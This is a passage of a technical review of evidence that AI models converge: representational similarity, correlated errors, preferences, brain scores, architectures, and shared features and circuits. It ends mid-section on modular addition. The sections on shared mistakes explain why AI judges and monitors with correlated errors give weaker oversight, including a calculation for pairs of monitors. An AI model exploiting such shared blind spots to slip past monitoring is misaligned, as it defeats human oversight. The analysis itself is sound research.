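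This global score also held up after the correction and generally rose with the models' ability. When You and colleagues also required the distances to match, both the local and global scores fell, and the trend with ability flattened. So models seem to group inputs similarly at both scales, but with much less similar distances between them.

### From a thousand pictures to 15 million

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the collection, which may be too broad to count as local. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by enlarging the collection while keeping the number of neighbours, k, at 10. The overlap between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. With k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

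In a small collection, the nearest neighbours of a picture of a car may be the other vehicles in it, and the nearest neighbours of its caption may be those vehicles' captions. Among millions of items, the nearest neighbours in the vision model can be cars photographed from the same angle, while those in the language model can be captions about the same make of car, so the two sets no longer match even though both are reasonable.

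When Koepke and colleagues set k to 1% of the items, whatever the size of the collection, the overlap stayed stable. They therefore interpret Gröger's result differently: the "local" agreement that survived the correction and the "global" agreement that disappeared both reflect the same coarse overlap, because neighbourhoods that cover 1% of the data test only broad categories. This also limits You's finding, at least for pictures and text, since agreeing on how the broad categories connect doesn't require agreeing on details within them.

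The overlap falls to 0.008, which is still far above chance in a collection of 15 million. But if two models had arrived at the same representation, they would agree at every level of detail.

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the 2024 trend had continued. The old trend line predicted that language models with better scores on reasoning and knowledge tests would overlap more with vision models, but models stronger than those in the original study did not. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, think the captions partly explain this. Among 21 language models, the correlation between exam scores and overlap with a vision model was 0.46 on the short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on careful descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 after they cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length, so caption quality seems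 to matter more than length. The correlation was strong for science questions but not significant for arithmetic.

These two findings are compatible. Herbst and colleagues used 1,024 items at a time, so their trend concerns coarse agreement. Koepke and colleagues found that better captions raise agreement between pictures and text, but the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words, and RSA remained at 51% to 58% of the level between two vision models.

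Similarity also varies widely from picture to picture, which the average doesn't show. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, rotated the representations of four vision models to align them as closely as possible, then measured how much the representations of each picture still differed. For the pictures with the smallest differences, similarity between vision and language models was up to twice as high as for the others. A tool that carries over well for some inputs might therefore fail for others, even between the same two models.

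### Similarity between language models

Most of this dispute is about similarity between image models and text models. But a probe or steering vector built on one language model will usually have to work on another language model, so similarity between models that take the same kind of input is more useful evidence. This similarity is also much higher than the similarity between image and text models.

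When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, pairs of models that handled the same kind of input still scored 0.35 to 0.62 on a related nearest-neighbour measure. The language pair they name is weak evidence because both models are OpenLLaMA in different sizes. But they also compared six language models across families, using captions for pictures from the same category, such as one breed of dog. The ranking of distances between these captions was almost identical across the models, with RSA scores of 0.94 to 0.98. Vision and language models differ on this kind of fine detail.

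Herbst and colleagues found a nearest-neighbour overlap of about 0.5 between Qwen3-8B, which generates text, and NV-Embed-v2, which turns text into vectors for search. The best overlap between a vision model and a language model on the same captions was 0.143. They also found that the final layers never gave the highest score and sometimes scored far below it. This limits the use of the theorem about identical outputs, which doesn't cover the layers where models resemble each other most.

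The high scores between language models may also overstate how similar the models are. Captions that share many words are likely to be neighbours in almost any language model, perhaps even an untrained one. The captions describe ordinary scenes, so the scores don't show whether two models represent deception or harmful requests in the same way. All the text-generating models that Herbst and colleagues compared are transformers, so their similarity is weak evidence about state-space or diffusion models.

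None of the measures directly tests whether a tool built for one model would work on another. Two models could give every input the same neighbours even though no linear map turns one model's vectors into the other's. A linear map could also stretch some directions and change many neighbours, yet a probe translated through it would still work.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic objection that a pattern of activity may correlate with dogs without representing them, so similarity scores may partly reflect incidental correlations. Probes have the same weakness. To show that a model uses a pattern, researchers have to change the activations and observe the effect on the output.

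### Shared mistakes

Researchers can compare models' behaviour without access to their internals. Wrong answers are more useful for this than correct ones. Any two good models will mostly agree on the correct answers, so that agreement is little evidence of similarity, but a question usually has several wrong answers they could give.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard. Each question had three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong would pick the same one a third of the time by chance. They did so 60% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, against 13% by chance.

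Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, as did models with the same base architecture, which here mostly means the same variety of transformer. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these factors. On Helm, an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy was associated with about 5 percentage points more agreement, compared with 2 points for sharing a company.

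Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. In its simplest form, it is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3 = 65% of the questions. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is 0.42. The full version of κ uses the probabilities the models give each option instead of only their top choices. Across 130 models, κ rose with ability, even though Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers. A preliminary analysis suggested that switching to an architecture such as Mamba may not be enough to make the errors more diverse.

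Work from 2026 also finds shared errors in newer models, though the amount varies greatly with the task. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examines models that judge which of two answers is better. On one benchmark, the errors of frontier judges from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models. The correlation between frontier and open-weight judges was only 0.07. Here, level of ability predicted shared errors better than which company made the models, but the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

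Correlations of this size greatly reduce the value of a second opinion. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges. If N judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent judges, which comes to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. With the same correlation, a hundred judges would be worth only 2.5.

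Some high figures overstate how similar models are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions. But when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so some correlation is unavoidable. This is also true of human forecasters, whose errors usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 according to the paper, so the models still look unusually alike.

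A faulty answer key could also make good models seem to share errors, because they would all be marked wrong for the same correct answer. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checks for this in a test of rough numerical estimates. Even on measures that limit the influence of extreme questions, the models' average errors were correlated at 0.64 to 0.67. An audit flagged 5.5% of the key's answers as possibly wrong, and removing them changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

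Models with correlated errors do not always fail together. According to *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all the models in one group were wrong on the same problems in about 5% of a mathematics set, but each of 130 graduate-level science questions was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models.

Goel and colleagues cite an argument that models with similar internal mechanisms make similar mistakes, so mistakes can serve as a rough guide to mechanisms. The reverse inference, from similar mistakes to similar mechanisms, is much weaker, because two models could both have learned a popular misconception from the web and still process it quite differently.

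Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gave 15 open-weight models true and false claims. They compared the models' written verdicts with those of probes that used the models' activations to classify each claim as true or false. The probes made fewer errors, but their errors were at least as correlated between models (0.28, against 0.25 for the written answers). So the shared mistakes don't arise only at the last step, when a model puts its answer into words. Some of the correlation may come from the probes, though, if the team trained them on the same labelled claims.

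With one type of probe, the correlation was 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. Using a monitor from a different family therefore helps less than one might hope. If two monitors wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept it is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each have an error rate of 20%, lowering the correlation between their errors (ρ) from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the chance that both are wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 15%, with ρ at 0.36, would reduce it to 6.8%. In the data, the difference between families was even smaller and sometimes went the other way.

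Similarity in open-ended writing is harder to measure, because there are no wrong answers to compare. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a claim that language models all write alike. Much of the reported similarity came from comparing answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which would make any group of writers look uniform. Some similarity remained after a fairer comparison.

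### Stated preferences

None of the theoretical results covered values, so measurements are the only evidence on whether those converge too. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. For each model they fitted a score μ and a spread σ for every outcome, so that the probability of preferring x to y is

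Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts the gap into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores predict the model's choices well, its preferences are consistent. Larger models were more consistent. The largest had less than a 1% chance of preferring x to y, y to z and z to x.

Larger models also had more similar preferences, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is due to overlapping training data. Training after the initial stage may contribute too, since companies that make chat models tend to want similar answers to questions about harm and fairness.

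The preferences are less stable than the consistency suggests. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models similar questions during different tasks, such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. The broad ordering of outcomes held across tasks, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. Models could therefore share a general ranking and still make different choices when two important outcomes conflict.

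A model's stated preferences may also differ from its behavior. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Mazeika and colleagues measured similarity in answers to questionnaires, so it would be risky to infer that a model trained mainly to win games or make money would come to share the values expressed in those answers.

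### Language models and brain recordings

A match between brains and AI models would be stronger evidence of convergence than a match between two AI models, because brains don't share an optimiser or a training set with AI models. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that compared language models with fMRI scans, which track changes in blood flow as a sign of brain activity.

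Most of the studies used the same method. A person reads or listens to a story in a scanner, and the researchers feed the same story to a model. They fit a linear map that predicts activity in each small region of the brain from the model's activations, then test it on parts of the story they left out of the fitting. The correlation between predicted and actual activity is the "brain score".

López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports the Platonic hypothesis, partly because several studies found higher brain scores in larger models. This trend is weak evidence for convergence, because a wider model gives the linear map more inputs, which can improve its predictions whatever the model has learned. One of the reviewed studies, by Lin and colleagues, compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design. Once they accounted for the number of dimensions,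 the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. Gröger and colleagues found a similar problem with width in CKA.

Other results suggest that the match isn't only an artefact. Merlin and Toneva found that some of it remained in the brain's language regions after they controlled for individual words and for how well the model predicted the next one. Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, about as many as a child might encounter, matched brains almost as well as models trained on billions. So brains and language models probably share some information about language, but most of the match appears early in training and doesn't keep growing as models get better at prediction.

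A high brain score can show that a model's activations contain information that predicts brain activity, but not that the model and the brain compute that information in the same way. Each region in an fMRI scan contains many neurons, and the linear map can combine the model's activations in whatever way fits the brain data best.

### Number-tuned units without training

Recordings from single neurons allow a closer comparison. Crows and monkeys both have neurons tuned to particular numbers of dots, and in 2019 Khaled Nasr, Pooja Viswanathan and Andreas Nieder reported similar units in an artificial network they had trained only to recognise objects in photographs. When shown dots, about a tenth of the units in the network's last feature layer each responded most to a particular number. As in the animals, the tuning curves were more symmetrical on a logarithmic scale than on a linear one.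 The network seemed to have arrived at the same code as crows and monkeys just by learning to recognise objects.

In 2021, however, Gwangsu Kim and colleagues found number-tuned units in an untrained vision network with a standard design and random weights. Their explanation was that some units in the earlier layers respond more as the number of dots rises, and others less. A later unit that combines the two kinds in the right proportions will respond most to some number in between. With thousands of units and random weights, many such combinations occur by chance.

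So the 2019 match doesn't show that learning leads different systems to the same solution, because the network's design and the choice of pictures can produce number tuning on their own. The evidence is also weaker because researchers find number-tuned units by searching through thousands of units for those that pass a test, much as others search through hundreds of pairs of layers for the best match.

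These units can still be meaningful in animals, whose neurons fire less when the animal is about to make a mistake. Evolution or development may even have used tuning that arose almost by default. But a similarity that appears in an untrained network isn't evidence that training or experience produced it. Comparisons between two trained models also need to be checked against untrained networks.

### Released models as relatives

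Released AI models are not independent cases, which affects every comparison between them. Most language models learn from large, heavily overlapping collections of web text. Nearly all developers train with some form of gradient descent, often with the same few optimisers (the rules for adjusting the weights). The training method alone can change a network's internals, as in the case of the two networks that drew the same skull. A shared method might therefore make models alike even if many other solutions would work equally well.

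Developers also train models on one another's outputs. In January 2025, DeepSeek released versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen that it had trained on text from its own R1 model. Some of the similarity between one of these versions and R1 would come from copying, even though different companies built the original models. Such links aren't always public. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though they knew of no stated connection between the two.

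The studies' samples also include related models. Gröger and colleagues used three families of language model, BLOOM, LLaMA and OpenLLaMA, the last of which is an open reproduction of LLaMA. Goel and colleagues left out pairs of models from the same developer, which removes the most obvious copying but not the effect of shared web text.

Huh and colleagues also acknowledged that existing models might resemble each other because their developers made similar choices. Researchers often try to build systems that reason like people, and they favour designs that run well on the available hardware. Existing models are therefore a small and biased sample of possible models.

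The similarity may come from shared data, shared methods, copying or the demands of the tasks. Whether it will extend to a system outside today's lineages depends on which of these produced it. Comparisons of released models can't separate these causes, because models that differ in architecture usually also differ in data, size and training. To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers have to train their own models and keep everything else the same.

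## Different architectures trained on the same data

In a controlled comparison, researchers train a transformer and a recurrent model of about the same size on the same text, with tokenizers and training procedures as similar as possible. If the models differ consistently, the architecture is the likely cause. If they are alike, the shared text might be the reason, so their similarity shows only that architecture matters little for models trained on that text.

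Models with different architectures can never be matched perfectly. Different kinds of layer contain different numbers of parameters, so developers have to adjust widths or depths to reach the same total. Developers have also spent years finding training settings that suit transformers, and a recurrent model may do worse with those settings than with ones tuned for it.

### Similar loss, different strengths

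Training lowers a language model's prediction loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. The architectures reach similar losses, though those of hybrids are slightly lower.

In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) built a hybrid version of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter transformer from the Allen Institute for AI, and trained it on up to 6 trillion tokens. A quarter of the layers in both models use full attention. The other layers of Olmo 3 use attention limited to the last 4,096 tokens, and the hybrid replaces these with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer closely related to Kimi Delta Attention. The hybrid needed 35% fewer tokens to reach the same loss on web text, and 49% fewer to reach the same score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. At the end of this training, it was still slightly behind Olmo 3 on code and general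 questions. It overtook Olmo 3 on both after further training, but by then the two training procedures differed more, for example in batch size.

An average over all tokens can hide large differences between kinds of token. In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) gave a transformer and a hybrid model the same passages and compared the probabilities they assigned to each next token. The hybrid typically gave about 4% more probability than the transformer to the right content word, such as a noun or verb, and about 2% more to the right function word, such as "of" or "the". The hybrid's advantage almost disappeared when the next token completed a long phrase that had already appeared in the passage.

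Li and Merrill also examined three 1-billion-parameter models trained on the same data: a transformer, a hybrid and a purely recurrent model. Late in training, the transformer and the recurrent model had nearly the same overall loss. But on tokens that completed a repeated five-token sequence, the recurrent model's loss was 0.10 to 0.20 higher than that of the two models with attention, so those models gave the right token roughly 11% to 22% more probability. The recurrent model offset this by doing better than the transformer on content words that didn't complete a repeated phrase.

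### Copying and recall

The recurrent model is weak on repeated text because its state has a fixed size. A state of B bits can take at most 2ᴮ different values, and there are 2ᵐ different strings of m bits. If m is larger than B, at least two strings must leave the model in the same state, so it can't reproduce both of them, however it was trained. Samy Jelassi and colleagues proved a version of this limit in 2024, and also proved that a two-layer transformer can copy very long strings.

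In practice, recall fails long before the state runs out of bits. One Gated DeltaNet layer in Olmo Hybrid stores about 550,000 numbers. At 16 bits each, that would be enough to write down more than 500,000 tokens. But the layer doesn't store a list of tokens. Each of its 30 heads keeps a matrix S, and in the simplest form of linear attention a head stores a value v under a key k by adding the product vkᵀ to S. If all keys have length 1, looking up the key kⱼ gives

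S kⱼ = vⱼ + Σ vᵢ (kᵢ·kⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the other stored pairs. The first term is the right answer and the sum is interference. The interference is certain to vanish only if every other key is perpendicular to kⱼ. Olmo Hybrid's keys have 96 dimensions, and no more than 96 vectors can all be perpendicular in that space. Gated DeltaNet reduces the interference by first erasing some of what the state holds under the new key, but no matrix of this size can store more than 96 arbitrary pairs exactly.

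Attention avoids this kind of interference by storing every key and value separately, which takes a lot of memory. Merrill and colleagues calculate that, for a 32,000-token text, a standard attention layer needs 512 megabytes, about 485 times as much as the recurrent layer.

The weakness also appears in large models. In 2024 Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia trained 8-billion-parameter models on the same data. Their pure Mamba models matched or beat a transformer on many tasks but lagged when they had to copy from the prompt, for example to look up a number in a phone book. A hybrid with only a few attention layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks. But Li and Merrill point out that Nvidia's hybrid and transformer also differ in other ways, such as how they encode a token's position.

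A few attention layers can make up for the recurrent layers' poor recall because any one of them can retrieve a token from anywhere in the text. On RULER, a set of tests of recall and reasoning over long texts, Olmo Hybrid scored 76.9 at 64,000 tokens and the transformer Olmo 3 scored 70.9, after Merrill and colleagues adapted both to long texts in the same way. A different way of adapting the hybrid raised its score to 85.0. At 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3 scored higher than the hybrid, at 95.8 against 92.8. The layers that the hybrid replaced could attend to only the last 4,096 tokens, so the result at 64,000 tokens doesn't show that recurrence is better than full attention for recall.

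### Tracking a changing state

Transformers have their own weakness when they must apply many small changes in order. In the shell game, for example, someone swaps cups and the player has to keep track of where the ball is. Program code contains the same problem when variables repeatedly exchange values.

A transformer processes all tokens in parallel, so its number of layers limits how many steps it can carry out one after another. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can follow arbitrarily long sequences of swaps among five objects within a single prediction. A transformer can avoid this limit by writing down the objects' intermediate positions, since each token it writes gives it another pass through its layers.

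Whether a recurrent model can do this task depends on how it updates its state at each token. Suppose the state holds two numbers, x and y, and the model should swap them. As originally designed, Gated DeltaNet multiplies the state by I − βkkᵀ, where I leaves the state unchanged and β lies between 0 and 1. With k = (1, −1)/√2 and β close to 1, both numbers become approximately (x + y)/2, so the difference between them is almost entirely lost. Merrill and colleagues doubled the βkkᵀ term, and the same k and β then turn (x, y) into approximately (y, x). Mamba's simpler update can't express such swaps in general, so under the same conjecture it has the same limit as a transformer.

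Merrill and colleagues trained small models to test these predictions, using the version of Gated DeltaNet that can swap:

| Task | Transformer | Recurrent model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a series of swaps | Accuracy drops quickly as swaps are added | Near perfect | Near perfect |
| Look up an entry in a list | Perfect | Accuracy drops for long lists | Perfect |
| Follow swaps to find a position, then look up the entry there | Accuracy drops | Accuracy drops | Stays high |

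The last task combines the other two. Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid can solve it at any length while neither of the hybrid's component architectures can do so alone, again assuming the conjecture for transformers.

Tests in ordinary language show signs of the same difference. Li and Merrill gave the 7-billion-parameter models short texts that assigned different attributes to two people or things, added filler, and asked which one had a given attribute. The hybrid stayed above chance at every distance, while the transformer fell below chance at some intermediate distances. When the task was to close a bracket opened earlier, the transformer did better at every distance.

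### Converting a trained transformer

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so several teams have instead replaced the attention layers of a finished transformer with recurrent ones. This also provides a way to ask which abilities depend on attention. Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025), in *RADLADS*, converted Alibaba's Qwen models into versions of RWKV, another recurrent architecture, in four steps:

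1. They copied the transformer's weights into the new model, including the weights that compute queries, keys and values.
2. They trained each recurrent layer to reproduce the output of the attention layer it replaced.
3. They trained the whole model to reproduce the transformer's next-token probabilities.
4. They trained it on longer texts. In some versions they skipped this step and used longer texts in step 3 instead.

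The process took at most 700 million tokens, less than 0.005% of what the original model had needed. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the scores before and after were:

| Test | Transformer | Converted model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 71.7 | 68.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.9 | 61.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 79.9 | 50.0 |
| RULER at 16,000 tokens | 69.7 | 16.5 |

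The converted model kept 92% of the transformer's margin over guessing on MMLU, but less than a quarter of its score on long texts. It may also have lost some ability to use its own reasoning. Goldstein and colleagues converted a second model, Qwen3-8B, and tested both it and the original on harder mathematics problems. When they doubled the maximum answer length, the original's score rose from 41.4 to 59.9, but the converted model's score rose only from 25.9 to 27.6.

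Goldstein and colleagues suspect that factual knowledge is mostly stored in the MLPs, which the conversion copies from the transformer. In support, they found that a converted model still worked reasonably well when they didn't copy the attention weights. If they are right, the high MMLU score is weak evidence that different architectures can hold the same knowledge, because both models store most of it in MLPs.

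The choice of recurrent layer also matters. *What Matters in Linearizing Language Models?* (Haller, Golde and Akbik, 2025) converted the same transformers into seven designs using one procedure. At 1.7 billion parameters, the Gated DeltaNet version kept 94.2% of the original's average score, while the plain linear attention version kept 70.9%. These percentages are slightly inflated because they include points a model could get by guessing. Kimi Delta Attention came sixth of the seven, although it had improved mathematics scores in the AliceAI trials, so a layer that does badly in a conversion may still do well in a model trained with it from the start.

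Recall was again the main loss. When Haller and colleagues hid a passkey in a text, the Gated DeltaNet version found it 99.4% of the time in 512 tokens, 81.8% in about 2,000 and 29.8% in about 4,000. All the other designs did worse at the longer lengths. Haller and colleagues attribute the decline to limits of the state that more training can't overcome. But they trained the models on passages of only 512 tokens, so unfamiliar length may explain some of it. Unfamiliar length can't explain why the best design found a long random identifier only 16.4% of the time even within 512 tokens.

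Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention to Mamba*, report a similar pattern after converting Pythia-1B, a transformer often used in interpretability research. In results rerun after they corrected an error in the paper's first version, the converted model had a perplexity of 14.01, against 13.86 for the original. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.) This comparison slightly favours the converted model because it had trained on text from the same collection as the test. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the converted model scored 32.7% and the original 42.1%. In about 80% of these passages the missing word appears earlier in the text, so a model with good recall has an advantage.

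These conversions show that a recurrent model can hold much of what a transformer has learned, but not that it would have learned the same things by itself. The similarity is inherited, as with homologous organs in animals. Moudgil and colleagues report that conversion without their intermediate step gave perplexities above 100. Ability tests also don't measure whether a converted model still refuses harmful requests.

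Subramaniam, Conwell and colleagues (2025), in *Network of Theseus (Like the ship)*, replaced GPT-2's attention layers one at a time with an older kind of recurrent layer. They trained the new layers to match the original's internal representations, using CKA or a version of nearest-neighbour overlap, and then trained the whole network to predict text. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 37.5 (lower is better). The new network reached 47 to 51, while an identical network trained without the matching step reached 119 with the same amount of computation. The recurrent network could therefore represent a much better solution than it learned through ordinary training.

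Matching the representations of an *untrained* GPT-2 worked almost as well, with perplexities of 50 to 58. An untrained network has learned nothing about language, so most of the benefit can't have come from copying what GPT-2 had learned. The matching seems to have put the new network in a state from which it could learn. Here, ordinary training missed a solution that the network could represent, which weakens the argument that larger models converge because they can all represent the best one.

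### Matching features in Mamba and a transformer

A model's abilities are only indirect evidence of how it works internally. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared the features of Mamba-130M with those of Pythia-160M, a transformer with the same tokenizer and training data. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after each layer of both models, which gave 24,576 features per layer. Then they ran a million tokens through the models and recorded how strongly each feature activated on each token.

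Researchers searched all of Mamba's layers for the feature whose responses correlated most with those of each Pythia feature. A correlation of 1 means the two features rise and fall together perfectly. The average best correlation was 0.74, and more than 30% of the Pythia features had a match above 0.95. Matching features also tended to appear at the same relative depth, so a feature from the middle of Pythia usually had its match near the middle of Mamba.

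An average of 0.74 is hard to interpret without knowing how high it could have been. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the search with two easier comparisons:

| Pythia's features compared with those of | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| The same Pythia model, with autoencoders trained again | 0.81 |
| A second Pythia model, trained from a different random start | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

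Two autoencoders trained on the same model learn partly different features, so their average match of 0.81 is roughly the ceiling for any comparison between models. Comparing Pythia, a transformer, with a second Pythia trained separately lowers the average by 0.05, and comparing it with Mamba, which has a different architecture, lowers it by only another 0.02. For more than 60% of Pythia's features, the best match in Mamba was about as good as the best match in the second Pythia. Results with RWKV in place of Mamba were slightly lower but otherwise similar.

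The average gives a lot of weight to very simple features. Wang and colleagues found that correlations near 1 mostly involved features that respond to one particular token, such as an opening bracket. More complex features, such as those for a theme, usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. The same was true between the two Pythia models, so this isn't specific to Mamba. But the concepts that matter for safety, such as deception, are surely among the complex ones, so the average is weak evidence of how well they match.

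Wang and colleagues did not test what the search would find by chance, for example by shuffling one model's responses. Chance can't explain the result for features that respond often. Over a million tokens, the correlation between two unrelated features typically differs from zero by about 0.001, and the best of Mamba's 590,000 candidates would reach only about 0.005. Features that respond to just a few tokens are more likely to match by chance.

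Repeating the comparison with an *untrained* Mamba would be a harder test. Both models read the same tokens, so a feature that responds to opening brackets might have a match in almost any network that receives brackets as input. Similarly, number-tuned units appeared in untrained vision networks. Wang and colleagues compared individual neurons and found almost no similarity between the models, which suggests that searching through many candidates isn't enough to produce high correlations. But they made that comparison with neurons instead of autoencoder features, so it can't show how many of the matched features depend on training.

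### A later comparison without a chance baseline

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) report in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* that 99.98% of Mamba's features have a strongly matching feature in a transformer. This figure is much weaker evidence for Wang's result than it appears.

Nagaraj and colleagues recorded only whether a feature responded to each token, not how strongly. They scored each pair of features by dividing the number of tokens on which both responded by the number on which at least one did. A score of 1 means the two features always respond together. They called a match strong if it scored above 0.35, but no pair scored higher than 0.41. If two features each respond to 1,000 tokens, a score of 0.41 means they have only about 580 of those tokens in common. Nagaraj and colleagues chose the cut-off after looking at the range of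 scores, and they acknowledge that they had no chance baseline to compare it with.

Such a baseline could change the conclusion completely. If two unrelated features each respond to a share p of all tokens, their expected score is

p / (2 − p).

The score expected by chance is 0.005 if each feature responds to 1% of tokens, but 0.38 if each responds to 55%. Sparse features are supposed to respond rarely, and if they do, 0.38 is far above chance. However, almost all 12,288 best matches fall between 0.35 and 0.41, which is odd because simple features, such as one for opening brackets, should score close to 1 if both models have them, as many of Wang's did. One possible explanation is that the features respond to far too many tokens and the scores are close to chance.

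The models also differ in size, as do their autoencoders. The autoencoder for Pythia-70M, the transformer in this study, had 32,768 features, while Mamba's had 12,288. Nagaraj and colleagues describe a Mamba feature that responds to several unrelated kinds of formatting, while its closest match in Pythia responds to only one. They suggest that Mamba's limited state forces it to combine them, but the smaller autoencoder might also produce this result because it has fewer features to represent them separately.

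### Autoencoders that disagree about the same model

The type of autoencoder also affects how much disagreement to expect. Wang and colleagues used an older type that penalises the total size of the features' responses. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders that instead keep only a fixed number of the strongest responses for each token. In one case, two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each were trained on part of Llama 3 8B. They differed only in their random starting values, yet shared 30% of their features. The older type was more consistent.

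If two autoencoders find different features in the same model, at least one of them has missed some features, or they have divided the same information differently. A feature with no match in Mamba might therefore exist in Mamba but be missing from the autoencoder's list. Autoencoders can also make models look more alike than they are, if they find only the easiest features to find and all models share those. Wang and colleagues raise a similar concern about rare features that their autoencoders might have missed.

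### The induction circuit in Mamba

Two models could share features and still compute them differently, so Wang and colleagues also looked for Mamba's version of the induction circuit. In a transformer, this circuit consists of two attention heads. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, the circuit predicts B when A appears again.

Mamba has no attention heads, so Wang and colleagues used path patching, a technique developed on transformers. They ran the model on a text with a different token in place of B, then inserted parts of that run's activity into the original run to see which parts changed the prediction. They found that Mamba works as follows:

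1. Before a layer updates its state, a short convolution blends the current token with the three before it. At the token *after* B, this blend contains both A and B.
2. Layer 17 of the 24 layers writes the pair into its state.
3. When A appears again, the same layer uses it to retrieve B from the state.

Replacing layer 17's state reduced the score for B by 8 to 10 units. Replacing the state of layer 20, the next most important layer, reduced it by at most 2. Both architectures therefore associate B with the token before it and use that association as a key, so Wang and colleagues conclude that the two implement the same algorithm.

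The transformer stores the information at B's own position, while Mamba stores it one token later. Changing what entered the state of Mamba's layer 17 at B's own position had almost no effect, while changing it at the next position reduced the score for B by 9 to 17 units. Wang and colleagues call this the "off-by-one" pattern, and it also occurred when Mamba had to work out who received an object in a sentence. Mamba could in principle store the information immediately, and they don't know why it doesn't. A researcher who knew the circuit only from transformers might test B's position, see almost no effect and wrongly conclude that Mamba had no such circuit.

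This is the best evidence so far in this comparison that two architectures trained on the same text can learn the same mechanism. But it comes from one small model and one of the simplest known circuits, and Wang and colleagues judged the similarity by eye instead of measuring it.

### Two circuits for modular addition, or one

Researchers can compare very small networks more completely, because they can try to explain everything the networks do. A popular test is modular addition, or clock arithmetic. The network receives two numbers, a and b, and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number n. On a 12-hour clock, n is 12, so 9 + 5 gives 2.

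In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer does this. It places the numbers around a circle, so that a has the angle θₐ = 2πka/n for some whole number k, and then adds the angles with the trigonometric identity

cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b,

together with the matching one for the sine. On the 12-hour clock with k = 1, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The angles add up to 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2.

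Later that year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues called this procedure the "Clock" and described an alternative, the "Pizza". They found the Pizza in networks whose attention weights were fixed to be equal, so that attention could only average the two inputs. The midpoint between 9 and 5 is in the direction of 210°. Doubling that angle gives 420° again, so the answer is 2. On a single circle, this fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 3 and 9 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The network avoids this problem by using several circles with different values of k, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another.

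The two procedures make different predictions about the scores a network gives to each possible answer c. For one circle, they are

Clock: cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c)

Pizza: |cos((θₐ − θ_b)/2)| · cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c).

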